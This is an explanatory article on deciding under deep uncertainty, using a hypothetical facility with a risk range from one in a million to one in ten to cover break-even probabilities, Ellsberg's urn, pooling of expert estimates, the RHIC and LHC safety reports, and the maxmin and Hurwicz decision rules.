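# Deciding under deep uncertainty: when to accept, escalate or refuse a risk whose estimate runs from trivial to catastrophic

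## What a wide risk estimate is and what can be done with one

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is the study of how to choose when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model of the situation or the possible outcomes. It draws on economics, decision theory and engineering, and planners use it for problems such as water supply, energy and climate change. One problem in the field is how to decide when a risk estimate is so wide that the low end would justify going ahead and the high end would justify stopping. Such estimates arise in nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight and AI development, where the worst accidents are rare or have never happened, so there is little record from which to estimate their frequency.

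A wide risk estimate can support opposite decisions. Suppose running a facility for a year brings 1 unit of benefit, a catastrophe there would do 1,000 units of harm, and analysts put the yearly probability of a catastrophe somewhere between one in a million and one in ten. The usual way to weigh a possible loss is to multiply its size by its probability, which gives the expected loss. At one in a million, the expected yearly loss is a thousandth of the benefit, and closing the facility would be foolish. At one in ten, it is a hundred times the benefit, and continuing to run the facility is hard to defend.

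Somewhere in between, the answer flips. Write *p* for the yearly probability of catastrophe. The expected loss is 1,000 × *p*, and it equals the benefit when 1,000 × *p* = 1, so *p* is one in a thousand. This is the break-even probability. In general it is the benefit divided by the cost of the catastrophe. (The calculation assumes that the year's benefit arrives even if the catastrophe does. If the catastrophe wipes it out, the figure becomes one in 1,001.)

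The break-even probability depends only on the stakes. For a decision, a range is wide if it extends from below break-even to above it. An estimate of between one in a million and one in ten thousand spans a factor of a hundred, but every probability in it favours running the facility. The analysts' actual estimate runs from a thousandth of the break-even probability to a hundred times it.

### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urn

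Economists have distinguished estimates like this one from ordinary gambles for about a century. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. People can measure it by calculation, as with a perfect die, or by counting cases, as with fires in a large class of buildings. Where counting works, pooling the cases turns a hazard into a fixed cost. Champagne makers, for example, lose a steady share of their bottles to bursting and include the loss in the price. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can neither calculate nor count, because too few similar decisions exist. Knight observed that the manufacturer will still form an estimate and judge how far to trust it. The owner of the facility is in much the same position.

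Knight nevertheless thought the distinction made no practical difference to someone facing a one-off decision. In his view, a person who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were equal. If he was right, a wide range needs no special treatment, and the owner should settle on a best guess and compare it with one in a thousand.

Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), challenged that view with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black and yellow, in a proportion the player does not know. The player draws one ball at random, but first makes two choices between bets, each with a $100 prize:

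| Choice | Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Exactly 1/3 |
| First | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Second | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Second | Black or yellow | Exactly 2/3 |

People very often pick red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second. Both times they take the bet whose odds they know. This seems sensible, but no single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that the player thinks red is more likely than black. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow implies that the player thinks black is more likely than red, because yellow wins in both bets. Changing the size of the prize does not remove the contradiction.

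The pattern also breaks the sure-thing principle, a rule that the statistician L. J. Savage had made central to the theory of rational choice. Within each choice, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet the player takes, so under this principle yellow should not affect which bet the player prefers.

Ellsberg collected answers to the urn problem informally, and they varied. The economist Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision analysis, tended to break them, felt guilty and went back to think again. Savage broke them too, and on reflection did not want to change his answers. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, reports a later experiment with ten red balls and twenty black or white ones, which found a dislike of unknown odds only as a secondary phenomenon. So it remains open how common Ellsberg's pattern is, and whether it is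 a mistake. But the algebra is not in dispute, nor is the fact that some careful people, after thinking it over, stand by preferences that no single probability can describe.

### Deep uncertainty and its levels

Ellsberg's player knows the number of balls, the colours and the prizes. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes of RAND (2003) wanted a term for situations in which less is known. They took "deep uncertainty" from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow and defined it themselves as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following: the model of how the system works, the probability distributions for its main variables, and the value of the possible outcomes.

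All of these problems can arise at the facility. Engineers may disagree about whether one failure can set off another and how often the first failure occurs. They may also disagree about whether to value the loss at 1,000 units, which affects the break-even probability but not the estimated range. Someone who values the loss at 10,000 units should accept the risk only if its probability is below one in ten thousand.

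Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in the *Introduction* to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, place four levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. At Level 1, people admit to some doubt but see no need to measure it, as with the daily mail delivery. Level 2 covers whatever statistics can describe, such as which supermarket line will move fastest. At Level 3, analysts can name a few plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them, and the sensible response is a policy that works tolerably in most of them, like leaving an umbrella in the car. Level 4 is deep uncertainty. In its milder form, 4a, analysts can still bound the future with many plausible possibilities, while at 4b they know only that they do not know what may happen.

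These boundaries are not settled. An earlier version, in Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel's *Deep Uncertainty* (2013), had five levels, including one for futures that people can rank by likelihood without giving numbers. In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level just below ordinary statistics for cases where people can defend imprecise probabilities but not precise ones. Taken at face value, the facility's range belongs on that extra level, since its ends have numbers. It belongs at 4a if the ends come from rival models and nobody can say which is right. If the most serious danger appears in none of the models, the facility is at 4b and the stated range is unreliable.

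The Channel Tunnel between England and France shows how a forecast can leave out its largest source of error. Marchau and colleagues report that most studies of future traffic ignored competition from low-cost airlines and how ferry operators would change their prices in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast. Wider error bars would have helped only if forecasters had widened them enough to allow for factors missing from their models.

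### Three meanings of a range

A risk estimate of "between one in a million and one in ten" can describe different states of knowledge, and a calculation that suits one can be wrong for another.

Suppose first that the owner asks ten specialists. The most relaxed answers one in a million and the most worried answers one in ten. This range reflects disagreement among the specialists, each of whom may be quite confident. Its width depends partly on who was asked. Adding an eleventh specialist might widen it and dropping the two outliers would narrow it, even with no new evidence about the facility. Ellsberg thought confidence in any one estimate could be low even where information was ample, if opinions conflicted. Walker and colleagues likewise hold that analysts cannot treat an uncertainty probabilistically when experts cannot agree on the probabilities.

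Now suppose a single analyst produces the range. The analyst imagines the facility running for millions of years under the same conditions and asks what share of those years would end in catastrophe. That share is a frequency, and because the analyst does not know it, they spread probability over its possible values, from one in a million to one in ten. Kaplan (1993), in *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties*, calls this "probability of frequency". Because every value carries a weight, the analyst can average them into one probability for the coming year and compare it with one in a thousand. Two analysts who agree on the lowest and highest values can still reach opposite decisions, for instance if one puts 99.9% of the weight close to one in a million and the other puts half of it close to one in ten.

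Ellsberg's urn illustrates a third possibility. Its contents rule out any probability of black above two in three and give no reason to favour any of the rest. The estimate is therefore the set of all probabilities that the evidence allows, with no weights on its members. Such a set has no average, so anyone relying on it needs a rule that works on the whole set, such as judging each option by its worst case. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) lists separate families of decision theory for sets with weights and sets without.

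Ellsberg largely granted the objection that a determined person can always come up with weights. The player can ask whether the experimenter has rigged the urn, and in which direction, and turn the answers into numbers. But the player may still have little confidence in those numbers, and adjusting the weights further can't express that doubt.

People often convert one kind of range into another without saying so. Giving ten specialists equal weight turns their disagreement into a distribution, while treating every specialist's figure as possible turns it into a set. Either move may be reasonable, but both are assumptions about the specialists rather than findings about the facility. It is useful to ask anyone presenting a range where its weights came from, if it has any.

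### Six possible responses

Someone with a wide risk estimate can do more than accept or refuse the risk. Each of the main options changes the risk itself, what people know about it, or who decides.

| Response | What it involves | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Recording a decision to go ahead with a stated risk remaining | None of the three; the risk now has a named person who answers for it |
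| Accept for a time | The same, but the acceptance lapses on a set date unless someone renews it | None of the three at first; it forces another decision |
| Reduce the risk | Making the catastrophe less likely or less costly | The risk |
| Investigate | Testing, inspecting or gathering data | The knowledge |
| Escalate | Passing the decision to a higher authority | The decider |
| Refuse | Not going ahead until the evidence can defend an upper limit on the risk | The risk, while the facility stands idle, at a cost of 1 unit a year |

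Much of this list is already in Knight, who listed controlling the future, predicting it better, choosing who bears the uncertainty, and avoiding the more uncertain lines of business. Knight also put great weight on pooling many cases, which doesn't help someone with only one facility.

When the range is this wide, even a large reduction in risk may not be enough. A safety system that makes every probability in the range ten times smaller still leaves the high end at one in a hundred, ten times the break-even probability. Only a hundredfold cut brings the high end down to break-even, at one in a thousand. Limiting the damage can also help. If the owner could hold the cost of a catastrophe to 10 units instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would rise to one in ten, the top of the original range.

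Investigation has a similar limitation. A study that narrowed the range to between one in 100,000 and one in 100 would remove a great deal of uncertainty but leave the decision unchanged. A study that showed the probability to be below one in 2,000 would settle the decision, even if it did not narrow the low end of the range. The facility may also be running during the study. If the true yearly probability is one in ten and constant through the year, three months of operation carry a 2.6% chance of catastrophe, which is an expected loss of about 26 units for a quarter of a unit of benefit.

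Escalation by itself does not change the risk. The director who receives the file faces the same range as the manager who sent it, but may have the money for a safety system or the authority to close the site. Organisations have reason to separate the choice of who decides from the analysis. NASA's risk management requirements, *NPR 8000.4C*, have a heading for individual accountability for accepting risk, separate from the requirements for the risk management process.

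Escalating or investigating a risk does not settle whether the facility operates in the meantime, so each needs an interim acceptance or a refusal alongside it. If nobody makes that choice, the facility keeps running when the default is "go unless shown unsafe" and stops when it is "stop unless shown safe."

### The order of the steps

Helgeson describes a "bottom-up" approach from climate planning that begins with the decision rather than the probability. The example is the reservoirs that supply metropolitan Boston. In a conventional study, analysts would forecast the region's future climate in as much detail as possible and then look for policies to suit it. The bottom-up study starts with the existing reservoirs and a target, a 95% chance of meeting all demand in any given year, and works backwards to the combinations of rainfall and temperature under which the reservoirs would miss the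 target. Climate scientists then need only judge between two conditions, "too dry" and "wet enough."

The break-even probability can do the same for the facility. The owner first lists the options, including a smaller or safer version of the facility, and values what each could gain and lose. The owner then calculates the break-even probability from those values and asks the specialists whether the evidence puts the probability above or below it, at one in a thousand. That is easier than locating a probability within a range that spans a factor of 100,000. The simplification has a drawback, as Helgeson points out for the reservoirs. "Above break-even" covers expected losses from just over 1 unit a year to 100, and an owner deciding how much to spend on safety will want to know where in that range the loss falls.

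If the whole range falls on one side of the break-even probability of one in a thousand, the comparison is finished. If it straddles break-even, the owner has to find out what kind of range it is and where its width comes from, and then whether a reduction or an investigation could move the whole range to one side at a tolerable cost. If neither can, the owner needs a decision rule suited to the kind of range. Before anyone applies that rule, the owner should check who has the authority to accept the risk, because that person will have to answer for the result. The last step is to record the acceptance or refusal, with an expiry date if it is interim. If the stakes change partway through, for example because an engineer proposes a smaller plant, the owner has to go back and recalculate the break-even probability.

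## Working out where the width comes from and what the average is

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a wide range needs no special decision rule. People should choose the option with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by how likely they think it is. For a single decision, uncertainty about a probability matters only if it changes the average probability. On this view, the owner of the facility can work out the average probability and decide by comparing it with the break-even probability of one in a thousand.

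### The case for using the average

Suppose engineers know that one plant has exactly a 5% chance of a catastrophe this year. At a second plant, they think the chance is equally likely to be zero or 10%. The overall chance of a catastrophe this year is then 5% at both plants, so an owner who paid extra to run the first instead of the second would not reduce the chance of harm.

Howard (1988) concluded in *Uncertainty about Probability* that anyone who is unsure of a probability, and must act without learning more, should use the mean of its possible values. He rejected the median, which some analysts had suggested. Width does matter when there are several plants or several years. Suppose the plant with the uncertain chance has an identical twin. The probability that both suffer a catastrophe is 0.5%, compared with 0.25% for two plants that each have a known chance of 5%. A catastrophe at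 one twin would also show that the chance was 10%, so the owner should double the estimate for the other.

All this assumes that the owner can put weights on the possible values. L. J. Savage, whose sure-thing principle Ellsberg's urn challenged, argued that a rational person always chooses as if they had such weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry sets out his six axioms. A person must be able to rank any two options, and the rankings must not form a cycle. The sure-thing principle must hold. The value of an outcome must not depend on the circumstances in which it occurs, and the size of a prize must not affect which event the person would rather bet on. The person must prefer at least one option to another. However bad an outcome is, attaching it to an unlikely enough event must not reverse a preference. Savage proved that anyone who obeys all six axioms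 chooses as if maximising expected utility, with one probability for each event.

A choice between two bets can reveal the probability an owner gives to a catastrophe. One bet wins a prize if a catastrophe happens this year, and the other wins the same prize if the owner's ticket is drawn from a box of 1,000. An owner who prefers the ticket thinks a catastrophe is less likely than one in a thousand. Repeating the offer with more or fewer tickets in the box narrows the probability down. But an owner with a wide range may be unable to choose at 100 tickets, at 1,000 or at 10,000. Many philosophers think this is not irrational, because rationality constrains the judgements people make but does not require them to make one. Ellsberg's players can choose, but many of them break the sure-thing principle.

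Another argument for precise probabilities is based on bets. Suppose the owner regards $1 as a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and $98 as a fair price for one that pays $100 if there isn't. A bookmaker can buy both from the owner for $99 and collect $100 whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* entry gives the general result that if someone's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a loss. It also gives two common objections, that the owner can refuse to bet and that a generous bookmaker could use the same prices to give the owner a sure gain. The argument also works only if the owner has a single price at which they would take either side of a bet. Someone who buys only at a low price and sells only at a much higher one can avoid sure losses without having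 a single probability.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, tried to close that gap with two bets on the same event, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it stays dry. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry, so taking both guarantees $5. Someone who puts the chance of rain at "between 10% and 80%" might turn down A, which is a bad bet if the chance is above 60%, and then turn down B, which is a bad bet if it is below 40%. They would have missed a guaranteed $5, even though they knew in advance that they would be offered both bets. Elga concluded that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, replied that people without them can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. In any case, Elga's argument requires a matching pair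 of bets, and the owner of the facility has no second bet that pays out if the first goes wrong.

These arguments show that an owner who has a single probability and faces a one-off decision should use the mean, but they don't show that the owner must have a single probability.

### Calculating it for the facility

The stated range, one in a million to one in ten, comes without weights, and the average depends on which weights the owner chooses. Simply taking the middle of the range gives different results on different scales. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten, the middle is the square root of the product of the two ends, or about 0.0003. On an ordinary scale it is 0.05.

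A more careful approach is to write down a whole distribution. If the owner has no idea even of the right order of magnitude, one option is to spread the weight evenly on the logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold band gets the same share. For a range from *a* to *b*, the density at *p* is then 1/(*p* ln(*b*/*a*)). Multiplying this by *p* and integrating from *a* to *b* gives the mean:

mean = (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

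For the facility this is 0.099999 divided by 11.51, or about 0.0087.

| Figure used | Yearly probability | Expected loss, for 1 unit of benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the logarithmic scale | 0.0003 | 0.3 units | Run |
| Mean, weight even on the logarithmic scale | 0.0087 | 8.7 units | Stop |
| Middle of the ordinary scale | 0.05 | 50 units | Stop |

The range contains five tenfold bands, each with a fifth of the probability. The top band, from one in a hundred to one in ten, contributes 90% of the mean, the next contributes 9%, and the bottom three together contribute 1%. The bottom three bands lie below break-even, so the owner thinks it 60% likely that the facility is worth running. The owner should still close it, because the mean is above break-even.

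For this reason, the mean risk of a wide range is usually higher than its middle suggests. An estimate of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 has the same logarithmic middle as the facility's range, but its mean is only 0.0004, which favours running. Extending both ends by a factor of 100 gives the facility's range and raises the mean about 22 times. The mean depends mostly on the top of the range. Lowering the bottom of the facility's range from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the mean only to 0.0054, while lowering the top from one in ten to one in a hundred reduces it to 0.0011.

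Consider a regulator with 1,000 such facilities, whose true probabilities of catastrophe are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale. If the regulator relied on the logarithmic middle, it would expect a catastrophe about once every three years. The actual average would be nearly nine a year, causing about 8,700 units of harm for 1,000 units of benefit.

Judging by the average can be less cautious than judging by the worst case. If a safety system cuts every probability tenfold, the high end of the range is still above break-even, so someone who judges by the worst case would still refuse. But the mean falls to 0.00087, which gives an expected loss of 0.87 units, and the owner should run the facility if the system is cheap enough.

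### Finding the source of the width

Before settling on weights, the owner should find out why the range is so wide. Wide ranges have four common causes, which need different remedies.

| Source of width | Example at the facility | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Natural variation | The danger is high in flood years and tiny in others | Shutting down when conditions are bad |
| Missing data | A new type of valve has run for only two years | Tests, inspections and records from similar plants |
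| Expert disagreement | Two engineers read the same records differently | Comparing reasons, then estimating again |
| Doubt about the model | The analysis may omit a way for a fault to spread | Independent models and outside review |

Suppose the probability is one in ten in a flood year, which comes once every twenty years, and one in a million otherwise. The average is 0.005, five times the break-even probability. More research into the average would be wasted, because the owner already knows it. If forecasters can predict flood years, closing the facility in those years gives up only a twentieth of the benefit and removes almost all of the risk.

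When the source of the width isn't obvious, the owner can vary one thing at a time and hold the rest fixed. If specialists given the same data and the same model still reach very different answers, the remaining spread comes from their judgement. If one analyst's answer changes a thousandfold when they switch to a rival model, the spread comes from the choice of model, and putting a longer accident record into the original model may not reduce it much.

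### Pooling the specialists' estimates

Suppose the width does come from disagreement. Ten specialists have compared their reasons, and one still says one in a million, two say one in 100,000, two say one in 10,000, two say one in 1,000, two say one in a hundred and one says one in ten. The owner can combine their answers in three simple ways, by taking the mean of the probabilities, taking the median or averaging the log-odds. To average the log-odds, the owner divides each specialist's probability that the event happens by the probability that it doesn't, averages the logarithms of these odds and converts the result back into a probability.

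| Method | Pooled probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.012 | 12 units |
| Median | 0.00055 | 0.55 units |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.0003 | 0.3 units |

The choice of method determines the decision. The mean depends heavily on the most worried specialist's estimate, but without it the mean would be 0.0025, which is still above break-even. Averaging log-odds gives more influence to very low estimates. If the most relaxed specialist said one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the mean and the median would not change noticeably, but the log-odds average would fall to 0.00008.

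Alex Mennen's essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for taking the mean of the probabilities. If one expert has the right model and nobody can tell which, the mean is the correct answer. It is also the natural choice for decisions, because expected losses are proportional to probabilities. Averaging log-odds can give inconsistent results. Mennen's example has three experts and three possible outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging their log-odds gives each outcome 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to less than 100%.

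A reader of the essay replied with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of a winning ticket at one in 100 million, and the tenth person puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which would make the tickets look like a bargain. Another reader simulated forecasters who watch the same events unfold but stop watching at different times. Averaging log-odds did better in the simulation, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from forecasters who had seen more.

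The experimental evidence also tends to favour log-odds. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested pooling methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The most accurate method averaged the log-odds and then moved the result further from 50%. This last step can help when people hold separate pieces of evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each puts the chance of another head at two in three. The pooled answer should be three in four if they saw different flips, but should stay at two in three if they saw the same one, as Neyman points out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024).

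It is hard to say how much of this carries over to catastrophes. Researchers can score geopolitical forecasts because the outcomes are soon known, and the usual score, the squared error, barely changes with differences between small probabilities. If the true probability were 0.012, a forecaster who said 0.0003 would score worse by only about 0.00014 on average. But the facility's owner, relying on that forecast, would estimate the expected loss at 0.3 units when it was really 12. For such a decision, the mean probability seems the safer default when specialists rely on rival models. Averaging log-odds is easier to defend when each specialist has already allowed for being wrong and has a good record on similar questions.

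### When the safety argument may be wrong

Specialists often give very low estimates because a calculation produced them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe *if the argument behind it is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the safety argument is sound". Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

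A safety report normally gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and, if it is flawed, there is a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the overall probability, making it about a thousand times the report's figure.

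The same formula applies to the facility. Suppose a report supports the low estimate of one in a million, and the owner would use one in ten if the report turned out to be wrong. A 1% chance of a flaw in the report then raises the average to break-even. If the owner would instead use the mean of the whole range, 0.0087, the average reaches break-even at an 11.5% chance of a flaw.

How often are such arguments flawed? Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get. Retractions miss many errors, so they took this as a lower bound. They also split the ways an argument can fail into three:

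- The background theory can be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated the Earth's age as 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.
- The model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7.
- The calculation can contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

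An argument is sound only if its theory and model are adequate and its calculation is right. The probability that it is sound, P(A), is therefore the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculation is right.

Doubt about the argument behind an estimate of one in a billion will usually raise the estimate, because it can rise a great deal but can hardly fall. An estimate of 99% would move down for the same reason. Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in ten million.

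### The particle-collider reports

The test case from particle physics is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start it, some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the alarm seems to have started when a physicist tried to calm fears about black holes.

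The laboratory asked Busza and colleagues to investigate, and their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physics ruled out a catastrophe. They and a second group, Dar and colleagues, also used observations to calculate upper limits on the risk. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and the stars have survived. Dar and colleagues put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

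In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied these limits by the world's population. Over the collider's planned ten years, Dar and colleagues' limit allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit from Busza and colleagues, one in 100,000, allowed for up to 60,000. In their first draft, they had set that limit at one in 10,000 and called it "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase they dropped after Kent complained. Dar and colleagues had also written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, although their limit allows a high probability of destroying the Earth over that time. As Kent stressed, these were ceilings on the risk rather than estimates of it, and the theoretical case for safety did not depend on them.

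Ord and colleagues extended the criticism by considering the chance that Dar and colleagues' argument contains an error. The argument has around 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the limit the argument was meant to establish. An error would not necessarily mean a catastrophe. Tegmark and Bostrom did find a flaw after RHIC had been running for five years. They pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected limit was less than one in a trillion a year, which is lower than Dar and colleagues' limit.

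The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was black holes. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord and colleagues asked what would have to be true for the risk to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and 6.5 billion people are alive, then the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below 1.5 in ten million. If only one argument in 10,000 of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody was entitled to assume so low a figure without a separate argument.

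That last probability is the weak point in their case, because a mistake in a safety argument does not make the catastrophe plausible. At one in a billion, the expected toll would be less than a thousandth of a death. The LHC analysis by Giddings and Mangano gives some support for a low figure because it has several layers. They argue first that any black holes would evaporate. Next, they argue that any that did not evaporate would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have shown them to be harmless. They also argue that, if both claims are wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this structure. If the layers are independent, all of them have to fail before anyone is in danger.

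### Arbitrary weights and tiny probabilities

The mean of 0.0087 depends on spreading the weight evenly on a logarithmic scale, a choice the evidence did not dictate. Spreading it evenly on an ordinary scale gives a mean of 0.05. Both choices follow the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them but does not specify the scale. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, Savage's axioms justify personal starting probabilities instead. Elga also says that having precise probabilities does not mean there is only one reasonable set of them.

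That defends the owner's right to choose weights, but it won't persuade a neighbour who chose different ones. Working out how much the choice matters is more useful. Suppose the owner spreads the weight within the top band, from one in a hundred to one in ten, evenly on the logarithmic scale. Any weight above about 2.6% on that band then pushes the mean past break-even, whatever the weights lower down. The owner and the neighbour can therefore ask whether the evidence justifies near-certainty that the probability is below one in a hundred, without settling the shape of the whole distribution. If one puts 1% on the top band, the other puts 5%, and nothing can show who is right, the average can't settle the decision, and they need a rule that doesn't require a single probability.

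Another worry is that averages let tiny probabilities of enormous losses dominate every decision. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. If any chance of a big enough disaster counts, anyone can block anything by describing one. Ord and colleagues considered whether dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world. Nobody can describe how it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. People also routinely accept tiny chances of terrible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill.

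Neither reply gives a cut-off below which a probability stops counting, but many real decisions don't need one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In the facility example, with the loss fixed at 1,000 units, a one-in-a-million chance adds only a thousandth of a unit to the expected loss, and nearly all of that loss comes from probabilities above one in a hundred. The worry about tiny probabilities is more serious when the size of the loss is also open to argument. If the owner valued the catastrophe at a billion units, the break-even probability would fall to one in a billion, and even the lowest specialist estimate would be a reason to stop.

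## Choosing a decision rule when no single probability can be defended

If the owner and the neighbour cannot agree on weights, they can keep every probability the evidence allows and use a decision rule that applies to the whole set. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules. Most lead to the same decision about the facility, though they differ in closer cases.

All of the rules compare the same two options. Running the facility for a year has an expected value of 1 − 1,000*p*, which falls from 0.999 units at the bottom of *p*'s range to −99 at the top. Stopping is worth 0 whatever *p* is.

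### The case for a set of probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley both argued that a set of probabilities can describe a reasonable person's beliefs better than a single one. Their main complaint is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Brian Hill (2018) illustrates this in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* with two urns of black and white balls. Someone has drawn a ball from one urn and put it back a million times, and half the draws were black. Nobody has ever drawn from the other. Someone who must name one probability will probably say that black has a 50% chance in each. Expected utility theory then requires them to be indifferent between betting on the two urns, but many people would rather bet on the one with the long record.

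Hill gives a medical version too. A doctor thinks each of two patients has a two in three chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's tests all support that figure, while the other's contradict each other. Hill thinks the doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second patient.

A defender of averages can answer that the difference should affect whether to order more tests, not what to do if there is no time for them. That answer is good if two in three is defensible for both patients, but weaker if the doctor gave a figure for the second patient only because someone insisted on one.

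When the owner has a set of probabilities instead of a single one, they can rely on a statement only if it is true of every probability in the set. Every probability in the facility's set is below one in five, so the owner can rely on the risk being below that level. But some are above break-even and others are below it, so the owner cannot decide from the set alone whether to run.

Under the unanimity rule, one option beats another only if its expected value is higher at every probability in the set, so neither running nor stopping wins. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss two related rules. Their "Liberal" rule permits any option that is best at some probability in the set, which would permit both. Their "Conservative" rule permits only an option that is best at all of them, which would permit neither. An owner who uses any of these rules needs something else, such as a default, to decide.

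*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines unanimity with a second test. A choice is "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative at every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's. No choice about the facility is objectively rational, but stopping is subjectively rational.

### Judging by the worst case

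That second test is maxmin expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its standard form in 1989. If *C* is the set of probabilities, then:

value of an option = the minimum, over all *p* in *C*, of its expected utility

Running the facility scores −99 and stopping scores 0, so the owner should stop. Under this rule the owner should stop whenever the top of the range is above one in a thousand, regardless of the bottom.

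Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that the rule follows from conditions on a person's preferences, much as Savage had done for expected utility. Two of the conditions are distinctive. The first is that mixing two bets, in the same proportion, with the same sure payment must not reverse a preference between them. (Expected utility theory requires this for mixing with any third bet.) The second, uncertainty aversion, is liking a coin toss between two equally attractive bets at least as much as either bet. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are equally attractive, and each has a chance of winning somewhere between 0 and 2/3. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a chance of exactly 1/3, however many of the 60 balls are black. Anyone who meets these two conditions and some more ordinary ones, such as having consistent rankings, chooses as if by maxmin with some set *C*.

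In the theorem, *C* is the set that fits the person's choices, which need not be the set that the evidence allows. Hill objects that this mixes up beliefs and attitudes. If one regulator acts on a set that reaches one in ten and another on a set that stops at one in a hundred, the second may have better information or may just be less cautious. We can't tell which from the sets alone, which is awkward when scientists are supposed to supply the beliefs and elected officials the caution.

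A more common complaint is that maxmin gives too much weight to one extreme probability. Suppose a second facility has a yearly probability of catastrophe between one in twenty and one in ten. Its expected loss is at least 49 units at every probability in that range, while the original facility might be almost perfectly safe. Maxmin still scores both at −99, because it uses only the highest probability of catastrophe for each. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use this kind of reasoning only when certain conditions hold, including that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum.

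### Mixing the best and worst cases

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise. The owner chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 for the worst case and gives the rest to the best case:

value of an option = α × (its lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (its highest)

With α at 1 this is maxmin. For the facility, running beats stopping if

−99α + 0.999(1 − α) > 0

which means that α must be below 0.999/99.999, or about 1%. An owner who gave the worst case only 5% of the weight would still value running at about −4 units.

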